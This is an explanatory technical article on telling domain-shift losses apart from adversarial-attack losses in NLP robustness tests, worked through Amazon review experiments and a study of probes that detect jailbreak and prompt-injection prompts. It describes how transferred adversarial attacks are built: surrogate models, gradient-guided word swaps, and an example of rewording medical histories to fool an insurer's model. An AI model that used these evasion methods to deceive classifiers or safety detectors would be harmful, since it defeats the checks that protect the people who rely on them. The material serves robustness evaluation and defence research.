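# Separating accuracy lost to domain shift from accuracy lost to adversarial attack in NLP robustness evaluations

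## Domain shift, adversarial examples and the problem of telling them apart

A natural language processing (NLP) model is robust if it still gives correct answers when its input differs from the text its developers used to train and test it. The difference can be unintentional, as when a model trained on book reviews has to classify reviews of kitchen appliances, or deliberate, as when someone edits a review to make the model misclassify it. Either can lower accuracy, and some evaluations apply both at once, so a low score could be due to either or both.

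### Classifiers, domains and shift

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. In sentiment classification of product reviews, the classes are often just "positive" and "negative". Developers usually train a classifier on reviews that already have correct answers, called labels, and then measure its test accuracy, which is the share of labelled reviews kept out of training that it classifies correctly. Some current classifiers get no such training. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) sent reviews one at a time to general-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with an instruction to reply "positive" or "negative".

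Test accuracy reliably predicts accuracy on new texts only if those texts resemble the test texts. Machine learning usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of text appear equally often in both. A difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) defines a domain as a pair, $\{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the space of possible inputs and $P(X)$ is a probability distribution over it. It defines a task as a separate pair, $\{\mathcal{Y}, P(Y|X)\}$, where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible labels and $P(Y|X)$ is the probability of each label given the text. A domain shift in this sense changes $P(X)$ but keeps the task the same, as when a model trained to judge whether reviewers liked one kind of product is tested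 on reviews of another, such as blenders.

In practice, Ramponi and Plank concede, NLP researchers use "domain" loosely, for differences of topic, style, genre or register, and they ask whether Twitter is one domain or many. With reviews, the experimenter decides what counts as a separate domain. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) treats 15 Amazon product categories as separate domains. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) splits restaurant reviews by cuisine, and also pairs short film reviews by experts with long ones by ordinary viewers, which differ in writing but not in subject.

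A shift can hurt a classifier because the new reviews contain words that were rare in training, or because familiar words now carry a different verdict. *A Comprehensive Review on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) gives the example of "unpredictable", which is praise for a play and a complaint about a car's brakes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, whose definition of a domain includes the rule that assigns the labels, put a ceiling on the damage. Write $\epsilon_S(h)$ for the error rate of a classifier $h$ in the domain that supplied its training data, and $\epsilon_T(h)$ for its error rate in the new one. Leaving aside the extra term for estimating from finite samples, their bound is

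$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The middle term measures how far apart the two domains are for classifiers of a given type. Two such classifiers may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and the middle term is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier of this type can achieve over both domains. If reversals like that of "unpredictable" are very common, no one classifier does well in both domains, so $\lambda$ is large and training on the first domain alone can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the second.

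This is an upper limit, and actual losses vary widely. *Investigating Cross-Domain Behaviors of BERT in Review Understanding* (2023) found that models trained on reviews of one type of product lost accuracy on reviews of another. By contrast, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports 14 pairings of training data and shifted test data in which a model that scored over 90% on the standard test did not fail on the shifted one. Evaluations therefore need to measure the loss from domain shift case by case.

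### Adversarial examples, direct and transferred

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model answer wrongly. In the notation of *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019), the model $f$ classifies the original text $x$ correctly, $f(x)=y$, and the altered text $x'$ wrongly, $f(x')\neq y$, although $y$ should still be the right answer. The idea came from image recognition, where changes to pixel values can be too small for people to notice. In text, anyone can see a changed letter or word, so attackers try to preserve the meaning instead. They misspell words, swap in synonyms or, less often, paraphrase. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "place" misspelled as "plcae".

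In a direct attack, the attacker creates adversarial examples using the model being evaluated. An attacker with access to the model's internals (a white-box attack) can compute which parts of the text most affect the output and edit those. An attacker with less access submits altered versions of the text, observes how the output changes, and keeps the edits that push it towards an error.

In a transferred attack, the attacker builds or borrows a different model, called the surrogate model, edits texts until the surrogate gets them wrong, and only then submits them to the model under test. This relies on adversarial transfer, the tendency of examples built to fool one model to fool another as well. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and Xu, 2026), for instance, uses a varied set of weighted surrogate ensembles to score how much each word matters, generates candidate edits from those scores, and keeps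 the candidates rated most likely to transfer. The paper describes transferable attacks on text as still underexplored.

The fooling rate, a common measure of adversarial transfer, can include errors that the attack did not cause, which is a serious problem when domains differ. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the rate as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of examples that fool the surrogate and $Q$ is the number of those that the second model also gets wrong. The formula does not require the second model to have classified the unedited text correctly. If that model was already wrong on a fifth of those texts because they come from an unfamiliar domain, those errors can count as transfer even though the edits did not cause them.

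### Two changes in one text

In the usual robustness test only one thing changes. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures the drop in accuracy from a set of clean texts to their attacked counterparts:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{I}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{I}[f(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}})=y_i]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each attacked text $x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}$ has its own clean original $x_i$, so the domain is the same for both.

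Transferred attacks can combine domain shift with adversarial edits. An attacker without the model's training data may train a surrogate on whatever labelled text is available, which *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) calls auxiliary data. Suppose the model under test classifies book reviews and the attacker has only DVD reviews. The attacker trains a surrogate on some of the DVD reviews, edits others until the surrogate misclassifies them, and sends those to the book-review classifier. They differ from ordinary book reviews both because they are about DVDs and because the attacker has edited them. The classifier might have misclassified some of them even without the edits. Researchers have run an attack of this design on Amazon product reviews.

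Domain shift and adversarial attack require different remedies. If a classifier fails because the text is unfamiliar, it needs exposure to that kind of text. Ben-David and colleagues studied classifiers that minimise a weighted average of the error on a large labelled set from the original domain and the error on a small labelled set from the new one. On sentiment data, a well-chosen weight worked better than using either set alone or counting every example equally. When the new domain has no labels, unsupervised domain adaptation uses unlabelled text instead. If adversarial edits caused the errors, more text from the new domain may not help, and the developer needs a defence such as training on adversarial examples.

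This division isn't strict. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) describes a training method that improved accuracy under attack. The method also beat conventional fine-tuning by about 2 points on average when models trained on one of five sentiment datasets were tested on the others. Li and colleagues, who treat adversarial editing as a form of distribution shift, cite some methods that help with one kind of shift and others that help with one kind but harm performance under another. In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) point to work on images in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no benefit under natural ones, and they call the question underexplored for text. A developer who misjudges the cause of lost accuracy might therefore still choose a fix that works, but has no good reason to expect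 it to.

### What "target" means

The two literatures use the word "target" in opposite ways. In domain adaptation, the source domain supplies the training data and the target domain is the new setting where the model has to work. In Ben-David and colleagues' example of a spam filter, the mail of existing users is the source domain and the mail of a new user is the target domain. *Recommendation Chart of Domains for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2020) follows the same convention for reviews.

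In attack research, the target is whatever is under attack. Gu and colleagues call the attacked model the target model and list "source model" as another name for the surrogate. Carry that over from models to data, and the "target domain" becomes the domain that the attacked model was built for. When the book-review classifier receives doctored DVD reviews, then, the target domain is DVDs in one literature and books in the other. (A "targeted attack" is something else again: an attack that aims at one particular wrong answer. With only two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the distinction disappears.)

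The terms "transfer" and "adversarial" cause less serious confusion. Domain adaptation is a branch of transfer learning, which involves no attacker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes domain-adversarial learning as training a classifier alongside a second component that identifies which domain a text came from. The method aims to make the classifier's internal representations of the two domains hard to tell apart, and it does not edit any text.

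The terms below avoid "target" altogether, and they hold from here on.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated model | The model whose robustness the test measures | Book-review classifier |
| Surrogate model | A different model on which the attacker builds the adversarial examples | DVD-review classifier |
| Home domain | The kind of text that developers used to train the evaluated model | Book reviews |
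| Other domain | A different kind of text for the same task, absent from that training | DVD reviews |
| Original accuracy | The evaluated model's accuracy on unaltered home-domain test text | Score on ordinary book reviews |
| Unperturbed accuracy | Its accuracy on unaltered other-domain text | Score on ordinary DVD reviews |
| After-attack accuracy | Its accuracy on adversarially edited text | Score on doctored DVD reviews |

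The scheme best suits classifiers trained on one kind of text, because a general-purpose language model prompted to classify text has no obvious home domain.

### The two-part identity

Write $O$ for original accuracy, $U$ for unperturbed accuracy and $A$ for after-attack accuracy on other-domain text. Then

$$O - A = (O - U) + (U - A)$$

The first bracket is the shift part and the second is the adversarial remainder. If the scores were 90%, 82% and 60%, the total loss would be 30 points, with 8 in the shift part and 22 in the adversarial remainder.

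The identity holds for any value of $U$, because it subtracts $U$ and adds it back, so the fact that the two parts sum to the total is no evidence about causes. Either part can also be negative. Suppose the other domain is easier, with $O$ at 85%, $U$ at 88% and $A$ at 70%. The shift part is then −3 points, and the adversarial remainder, at 18 points, is larger than the whole 15-point loss. An easier test set appeared in *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of language models under several kinds of shift, where a change in the mix of classes did not reduce accuracy at either of two model sizes because the news dataset with the changed mix was easier than the average in-domain test.

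An evaluation still has to show that unfamiliarity caused the shift part and that the attacker's choice of edits caused the remainder. Figures from *SHIFT-JEV* show how the first inference can go wrong. The language model Qwen3-4B scored 91.1% on the tasks that the study counts as in-distribution and 55.4% on Banking77, a set of customer queries to a bank, a gap of 35.7 points. But both scores come from the frozen model, before any fine-tuning in the study, so familiarity gained in that fine-tuning cannot explain the gap. Banking77 also has many possible answers, which makes it a harder test for almost any model, and $O - U$ does not distinguish the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

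Misspellings and odd synonyms can make a review harder to classify even when nobody chose them to mislead the model. The adversarial remainder, $U - A$, doesn't separate this loss from any further loss caused by the attacker's search.

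## The three-accuracy comparison in a sentiment experiment

In *Learn2Weight*, Datta (2022) attacked sentiment classifiers with edited reviews from product categories absent from their training data, and reported original ($O$), unperturbed ($U$) and after-attack ($A$) accuracy for each combination. The paper is named after its proposed defence, a second network that reads each incoming text and predicts how to adjust the classifier's weights to suit it. All the scores below come from undefended models.

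### How the attack works

Datta motivates the attack with a case of insurance fraud. An insurer's model reads patients' medical histories and rates their risk of opioid abuse as high or low. A physician who wants a low rating has no access to the model or the insurer's data, and needs to know only what task the model performs. The physician can train a separate model on the histories they have from some painkiller patients, look for rewordings that change its rating (Datta suggests replacing "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence"), and send the reworded history to the insurer.

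With product reviews, the attack runs as follows:

1. The defender trains the evaluated model on home-domain reviews, for example of books.
2. The attacker collects labelled reviews of something else, for example magazines, and trains a surrogate model on them.
3. The attacker runs the surrogate on magazine test reviews and keeps the ones it classifies correctly.
4. The attacker edits those reviews to make the surrogate misclassify them.
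5. The attacker shows the edited reviews to the book model.

For the editing, Datta adapts the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which comes from image recognition. It uses the surrogate's loss $L$, a number that grows as the surrogate gives less probability to the correct label $y$. The method works out how each number in the input $x$ affects the loss, then moves all of them a little in whichever direction makes the loss larger:

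$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the surrogate's weights and $\varepsilon$ the step size. The attacker can compute all of this because the surrogate is the attacker's own model.

A small step of this kind turns one image into another, but it doesn't work directly on text. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and nudging those numbers rarely produces the list for another word. Datta therefore follows a 2016 method from Papernot and colleagues that swaps a word for the vocabulary word that best matches the direction of the gradient. In the appendix, Datta describes a loop that can edit up to 40% of the words in a review. Datta also asserts that the choice of editing algorithm would not affect the attack's performance.

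Forty per cent is a large share of the words to change, and the results often aren't normal English. In one baby-product review, a child who was "4 months old" and "a little intimidated" by some toys becomes "4 weeks senior" and "a modest harassed". The edits changed a book model's answer from positive to negative. Datta chose printed examples like this one from reviews that both the surrogate and the evaluated model classified correctly before editing, so the edits must have caused those errors. The after-attack accuracies may include errors that the edits didn't cause, because step 3 checks only the surrogate's answers.

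According to Datta, most earlier work on adversarial transfer used a surrogate trained on the same dataset as the evaluated model or on a separate portion of it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that also covers text, uses "cross-dataset" for transfer between models trained on different data distributions and "cross-domain" only when the task also changes. Datta's attack is cross-dataset by those definitions, although Datta calls it "similar-domain".

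### The data and the three scores

Datta sampled from 25 Amazon product categories, each with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, in a benchmark that Blitzer and colleagues introduced in 2007. The main results cover books, magazines, baby products and DVDs. An 80–20 split between training and test data leaves about 400 test reviews in each category.

According to Hugging Face's *multi domain sentiment* page, the labels come from the reviewers' own ratings of one to five stars, which users of the collection can convert into two classes. A label therefore applies to a whole review, and a passage from that review may express the opposite sentiment. Another of Datta's baby-product examples is labeled "positive" even though its writer was "annoyed with having anything strapped across my belly".

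The classes may not be exactly equal in size. *Mixup Regularized Adversarial Networks for Multi-Domain Text Classification* (2021) gives the figure of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews for a version with only four categories, which include neither magazines nor baby products. For *Adversarial Multi-task Learning for Text Classification*, Liu, Qiu and Huang (2017) extracted labelled reviews from the same raw collection and had 1,900 baby reviews and 1,970 magazine reviews across their training, development and test sets. Datta may have extracted them differently. An imbalance that small would hardly affect the results, but the class balance matters for interpreting scores below 0.5.

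Datta used several kinds of model, from logistic regression to BERT, a pretrained language model. The main results table has one score per combination of domains and does not break the scores down by type of model.

Datta measured unperturbed accuracy by running the evaluated model on the complete, unedited test set of the other domain. Datta wanted to show that any loss is "not from domain shift alone but from adversarial transferability". This means both that domain shift cannot explain the whole loss and that adversarial transfer explains the rest, and the two claims need different evidence.

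Elsewhere in the paper, Datta judges the attack's success by the gap between original and after-attack accuracy, with a wider gap meaning a more successful attack. That gap includes the accuracy lost to domain shift, so this measure overstates the attack's effect.

### Splitting the drop for the book model

The book model's original accuracy was 0.880. The table shows how it changed on reviews from the three other categories. The last three columns and all the sums that follow are calculated from Datta's scores and do not appear in the paper.

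| Reviews shown to the book model | Unperturbed accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Total drop (points) | Shift part (points) | Adversarial remainder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 0.745 | 0.395 | 48.5 | 13.5 | 35.0 |
| Baby | 0.726 | 0.398 | 48.2 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| DVD | 0.646 | 0.421 | 45.9 | 23.4 | 22.5 |

The three attacks look about equally strong by total drop in accuracy, since the totals differ by less than 3 points. They differ much more in the share of the drop that was present before any words were edited. That share was 28% with magazine reviews and 51% with DVD reviews, so the attacker's edits account for at most 49% of the drop with DVD reviews.

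The other two evaluated models, trained on magazine and baby-product reviews, lost even more accuracy to the change of domain, between 22.1 and 29.7 points. They lost a further 25.9 to 35.8 points to the attack. The magazine model, when tested on DVD reviews, lost 29.7 points to the domain change and another 29.7 to the attack.

For magazine reviews, the shift part probably reflects unfamiliarity rather than difficulty. Liu, Qiu and Huang trained a separate classifier for each category, and the basic version (an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word) misclassified 20.5% of book reviews but only 10.8% of magazine reviews. Magazine reviews therefore seem easier, at least for a model trained on them, yet Datta's book model did worse on them than on book reviews.

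The comparison supports Datta's first claim. If domain shift on unedited text explained the whole drop, the book model should have scored about 0.745 on the edited magazine reviews, but it scored 0.395. The two scores don't cover exactly the same reviews, and both have sampling error, but neither is likely to explain a 35-point gap.

It doesn't establish the second claim, that the remainder is all adversarial transfer. The edits were frequent and often ungrammatical, so garbled wording alone may account for some of the 35 points. Some edits may also have changed what a review says about the product.

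Other experiments provide good evidence that attacks on text can transfer. SEP-Attack (Liu et al., 2026) builds its edits on surrogate models for the same dataset as the texts under attack, so the domain doesn't change. On Yelp reviews, its attack success rate was 93.0% against BERT and between 64.4% and 72.9% against three general-purpose language models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5). These rates count only texts that the evaluated model classified correctly before the edits, which removes errors due to unfamiliarity. However, the attacker had up to ten attempts at each text and needed only one to work.

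*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* reports attack success rates of up to 50.81% with one query per text, in tests on models that included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker trained the surrogate model on 50 of the attacked texts, using labels from the evaluated model.

These results make it plausible that transfer produced much of Datta's remainder, but they can't be used to estimate how much. Neither attack involved transfer from one kind of review to another, and both attackers had information that Datta's attacker lacks. The attacks' success rates also include any errors that the same number of careless edits would have caused.

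### Why accuracy below 0.5 matters

The book model's after-attack accuracies are all below 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing between two equally common classes. This comparison with guessing provides some information about the remainder beyond its size.

Suppose the edits had destroyed every clue to the reviewer's opinion. The model would still have to answer, and might say "positive" with some probability $q$, whatever the correct label. It would then be right on a share $q$ of the positive reviews and $1-q$ of the negative ones:

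$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The result is 0.5 for any $q$, so a model that always predicts "negative" has the same expected accuracy as one that guesses at random. Losing information can therefore lower expected accuracy to 0.5 but no further. For it to fall below 0.5, a model's predictions must be negatively correlated with the correct labels. Flach (2007), in *UAI'07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, points out that inverting the predictions of a worse-than-random classifier makes it better than random. Reversing all the book model's predictions on the edited magazine reviews would raise its accuracy from 0.395 to 0.605.

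This limits how much of the remainder could come from lost information alone. On magazine reviews, losing information could have lowered accuracy from 0.745 to 0.5, which is 24.5 of the 35.0 points. The other 10.5 points require some systematic reversal. The corresponding minimum is 10.2 points for baby reviews and 7.9 for DVDs. The true amount of reversal could be higher, because the edits may not have destroyed all the information.

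Adversarial transfer would produce this kind of reversal. In a two-class task, the attacker looks for edits that flip the surrogate from the right class to the wrong one, not just edits that make it uncertain. If the book model relies on some of the same words as the magazine surrogate, edits that push the surrogate from "positive" to "negative" will tend to push the book model the same way. Careless edits aren't chosen to cause errors, so there is less reason to expect them to favour the wrong class.

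Datta's own explanation fits these scores less well. Datta argues that edited reviews lack features that both indicate the class and mean the same thing across domains, so a model trained on another domain struggles to classify them. A shortage of useful features would explain accuracy falling towards 0.5, but not below it. Datta says in the appendix that a very distant domain would leave a model at chance accuracy, and the same limit should apply to any explanation based only on missing information.

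Datta also applies Ben-David and colleagues' bound to the attack, treating the edited reviews as a separate domain. The book model's error rate is 0.605 on edited magazine reviews and 0.120 on ordinary book reviews. The bound therefore implies that the distance between the two sets of text plus $\lambda$ is at least 0.485, which equals the total drop in accuracy. That distance includes both the change from books to magazines and the editing, so the bound doesn't separate their effects.

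The below-chance argument assumes equal classes among the reviews that the attacker edited. Even if the full test sets are balanced, these reviews may not be, because step 3 removes the ones the surrogate misclassified, and the surrogate could be more accurate on one class than the other. For a model to score 0.395 by always giving the same answer, 60.5% of the remaining reviews would have to belong to the other class. With balanced test sets, that would happen if the surrogate were right on, say, 98% of positive reviews and 64% of negative ones, and the book model then labeled every review negative. Such an imbalance seems unlikely to explain the results, since all nine combinations of evaluated model and other domain have after-attack accuracies between 0.343 and 0.421. Confirming this would require the class proportions after filtering.

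Alternatively, the reversal may have occurred because the edits changed the reviews' correct labels. In one of Datta's DVD examples, a "very good" workout becomes an "awfully okay" one. If more than half of the reviews changed sentiment in this way, a model that classified every edited review correctly would still score below 0.5 against the old labels.

### Figures that do not agree

Several of the paper's figures contradict one another. In the discussion of the book model, Datta gives an after-attack accuracy of 0.398 for magazine reviews and 0.421 for baby reviews. In the main results table, those are the scores for baby and DVD reviews, while magazine reviews have 0.395. The mismatch appears in both the preprint and the conference version. Some domain pairs also have their scores swapped in the table after the main results table.

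Even with these swaps, domain shift doesn't explain the whole drop. If the lowest of the nine unperturbed accuracies in the main table (0.624) were paired with the highest after-attack accuracy (0.421), a gap of 20.3 points would remain. The swaps don't affect the below-chance argument either, because all nine after-attack accuracies are below 0.5. They matter more for comparisons between particular domains, where the differences are often only a few points.

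The discrepancy in transfer loss is more serious. Datta uses this quantity to measure how far apart two domains are, and defines it as the evaluated model's error rate on the other domain minus its error rate on its home domain:

$$\text{transfer loss} = (1-U)-(1-O) = O-U$$

Transfer loss is thus the same as the shift part. For the book model and magazine reviews, the accuracies give a transfer loss of $0.880 - 0.745 = 0.135$, but Datta reports 0.000. For baby and DVD reviews, the same subtraction gives 0.154 and 0.234, but Datta reports 0.017 and 0.071. None of the nine reported values matches the difference between the accuracies.

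The transfer losses may have come from different models or a separate run, but that is a guess. If the transfer losses are right and the unperturbed accuracies are wrong, the book model lost no accuracy by moving to magazine reviews, and the remainder is the whole 48.5-point drop. If the accuracies are right, the shift part is 13.5 points and the remainder is 35.0. Datta's first claim holds either way, because the remainder is at least 35.0 points.

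The two sets of figures can rank the domains differently. For the magazine model, Datta's transfer losses make book reviews the most distant of the three other domains, at 0.079, and baby reviews the closest, at 0.010. The losses calculated from the accuracies are 0.221 for books, 0.297 for DVDs and 0.287 for baby products, which makes books the closest.

That affects another of Datta's main findings, that attacks are stronger when the attacker's domain is more similar to the home domain. Datta bases this finding on two correlations. After-attack accuracy tends to be lower where transfer loss is lower, and also where the two domains share more of their vocabulary. The shared-vocabulary scores are also a problem, because the score is 0.455 when books are the home domain and magazines the other domain, but 0.260 the other way round, although two vocabularies have the same words in common in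 either direction. Dividing by the size of just one vocabulary would make the score depend on direction, but no fixed set of vocabulary sizes for books, magazines and baby products reproduces all six scores between them.

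## Original accuracy as the reference point

The book model's shift part on magazine reviews was 13.5 points. Attributing that loss to unfamiliar text assumes that the model would have matched its original accuracy, 0.880, on magazine reviews if its developers had trained it on them. This assumes that magazine reviews are about as easy to classify as book reviews. It also assumes that the 0.880 reflects an ability to judge reviews rather than to exploit the quirks of one collection of book reviews. Either assumption can fail, and the first one does for these reviews.

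### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Oved and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue for a second reference score, which is the accuracy that a model trained in the other domain achieves there. Their "source" is the home domain and their "target" is the other domain. Write $T$ for the new score, and keep $O$ for original and $U$ for unperturbed accuracy. Their three quantities are then

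$$\text{source drop} = O - U$$
$$\text{target drop} = T - U$$
$$\text{in-domain difference} = O - T$$

The source drop is the same thing as the shift part. The target drop compares two models on the same kind of text, one trained on it and one not, so the difficulty of the text affects both scores. The in-domain difference compares two models that are each working on familiar text. If it is positive, the other domain is harder. Adding the last two quantities cancels $T$:

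$$\text{source drop} = \text{target drop} + \text{in-domain difference}$$

Suppose a classifier scores 90% in its home domain and 75% in another, a source drop of 15 points. If a classifier trained in the second domain scores 80% there, the target drop is 5 points, and the other 10 arise because the second domain is harder. If the classifier trained there scores 70% instead, the target drop is −5. The first classifier then outperforms the one trained in that domain, so it would be odd to say it failed to cope with the shift, even though its accuracy fell by 15 points.

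The signs of the two drops give four scenarios.

| Source drop | Target drop | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The model loses accuracy by either reference |
| Positive | Negative | The other domain is harder, and the model beats one trained there |
| Negative | Positive | The other domain is easier, which hides a real loss |
| Negative | Negative | The model loses nothing by either reference |

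An evaluation that reports only the source drop can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. The third row is the more dangerous for a developer because accuracy rises when the model moves to the new domain, so nobody looks for a problem, even though a model trained on the new text would do better.

The source drop and the target drop can differ for particular shifts, including the worst ones, but their averages over any set of domains are equal when every ordered pair counts equally. For each shift, the two drops differ by the difference in in-domain accuracy between the two domains. If the same kind of model moves from domain A to domain B and also from B to A, that difference has the same size in both directions but the opposite sign, so it cancels in the average.

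Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on seven NLP tasks, with 21 models and more than 14,000 domain shifts. Some models were fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples of the task. Others were few-shot language models, which get a handful of labelled examples in the prompt. Both kinds lost accuracy under domain shift. A large source drop often came from a move to a harder domain rather than a real failure of robustness. Fine-tuned sentiment classifiers were an exception. Their worst target drop was larger than their worst source drop, so relying on the source drop alone can understate the worst case for sentiment.

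The study also found that fine-tuned models did better in their home domain, while few-shot models often did better in the other domain. This affects rankings by source drop, because a fine-tuned model starts from a higher home score and can have a larger drop than a few-shot model even when the two are equally accurate in the other domain.

### The book model measured against a magazine model

The Amazon review experiment includes a model trained on magazine reviews, which scored 0.960 on other magazine reviews. That score is $T$ when the book model is tested on magazine reviews. The reverse shift can also be measured, since the magazine model scored 0.739 on book reviews. The published table lists only accuracies, and the drops below are calculated from them.

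| Move | Original accuracy | Accuracy of a model trained there | Unperturbed accuracy | Source drop (points) | Target drop (points) | In-domain difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books to magazines | 0.880 | 0.960 | 0.745 | 13.5 | 21.5 | −8.0 |
| Magazines to books | 0.960 | 0.880 | 0.739 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 8.0 |

The source drop of 13.5 points understates how much accuracy the book model loses because it wasn't trained on magazine reviews. Magazine reviews are easier, so a model trained on them would have scored 8 points higher on them than the book model does on book reviews. Measured against that model, the book model loses 21.5 points.

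The magazine model looks much less robust than the other model by source drop (22.1 points against 13.5), but more robust by target drop (14.1 against 21.5). The two models have almost the same accuracy on each other's reviews (0.739 and 0.745), so nearly all of the apparent difference in robustness comes from the choice of reference score.

Sampling error is unlikely to account for the in-domain difference. With about 400 test reviews per category, and treating each score as the result of a single model, the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 1.9 points. Unequal training data is not an obvious explanation either, since both models had nominally the same number of training reviews. Training set size is worth checking in any such comparison, because a low $T$ can mean that the other domain is hard or that its model had too little training data.

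If the conflicting transfer loss of 0.000 for this pair of domains were right, the book model's source drop would be zero, but its target drop would still be 8 points. So the book model loses some accuracy to unfamiliarity under either version of the figures, provided that the 0.960 is correct.

The adversarial remainder depends on neither $O$ nor $T$, so it stays at 35.0 points for magazine reviews. The share of the total loss that domain shift appears to explain rises from 28% when measured from 0.880 to 38% when measured from 0.960, where the total loss is 56.5 points. Most of the loss is due to the attack in both cases, but the exact percentage depends on the choice of reference point, which authors seldom mention.

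### When the reference score is inflated

A model can achieve high original accuracy partly by relying on features of the test collection that have little to do with the task. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this for classifiers that label language model prompts as malicious or benign. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, which try to bypass a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which try to override its instructions, sometimes from inside an email or a web page. The classifiers are linear probes, simple models whose input is the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes the prompt.

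Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and evaluated the same kind of probe in two ways. In five-fold cross-validation, prompts from every dataset appear in both training and test sets. For leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, leaving 17, then trained the probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

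The scores are AUCs, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. This drop did not appear on the official test portions of six datasets, where the AUC was 0.997, because those prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. For three other language models, the gaps between cross-validation and left-out datasets were 8.0, 15.4 and 16.5 points.

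For the six datasets with official test portions, Fomin also reports accuracies.

| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training left it out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

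These gaps are close relatives of the target drop. Each row compares a probe that trained on a dataset with one that didn't, on prompts from that dataset, so a difference in difficulty between datasets can't explain the gap. (The match isn't perfect, because the two columns use different samples of each dataset, and the first probe trained on the other datasets too.)

That points to a weakness in the target drop itself, which replaces one in-domain score with another that can also be inflated. If a probe reaches 94.5% on Jayavibhav partly by learning how that dataset's compilers wrote their malicious prompts, some of the 25.4-point gap comes from losing those cues rather than from getting worse at recognising attacks. Similarly, if regularities peculiar to that set of magazine reviews helped the magazine model reach 0.960, the drop caused by unfamiliarity is less than 21.5 points.

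### Did shortcuts cause the gap?

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a probe can classify prompts from these 11 correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 89.1% accuracy from the same internal numbers, and with 96.6% accuracy after a sparse autoencoder had processed them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses those numbers as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept.

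This shows that the shortcut was available, not that the probes took it. To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, $w_j$, with its weight after dataset $i$ was left out of training, $w_j^{(-i)}$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means that the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. A value near 0 means that it loses its weight when some dataset is missing, and a negative value means that it starts to count towards the opposite answer. With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts. That share ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

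However, removing those 14 features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin attributes this to other features taking over their role, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Single-class datasets cannot fully explain the gap either, because it was still 12.5 points among five datasets with a real mixture of malicious and benign prompts.

Part of the pooled gap could also arise because the probes' scores fall in different ranges. Leaving datasets out produces 17 probes, and the pooled AUC ranks all their scores together. The best threshold for calling a prompt malicious varied widely between probes. A probe might therefore rank the prompts within a new dataset quite well and still lower the pooled AUC because its scores are higher or lower than those of the other probes. This is a real failure for a developer who must set one threshold in advance, but it differs from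 being unable to tell an attack from an ordinary request.

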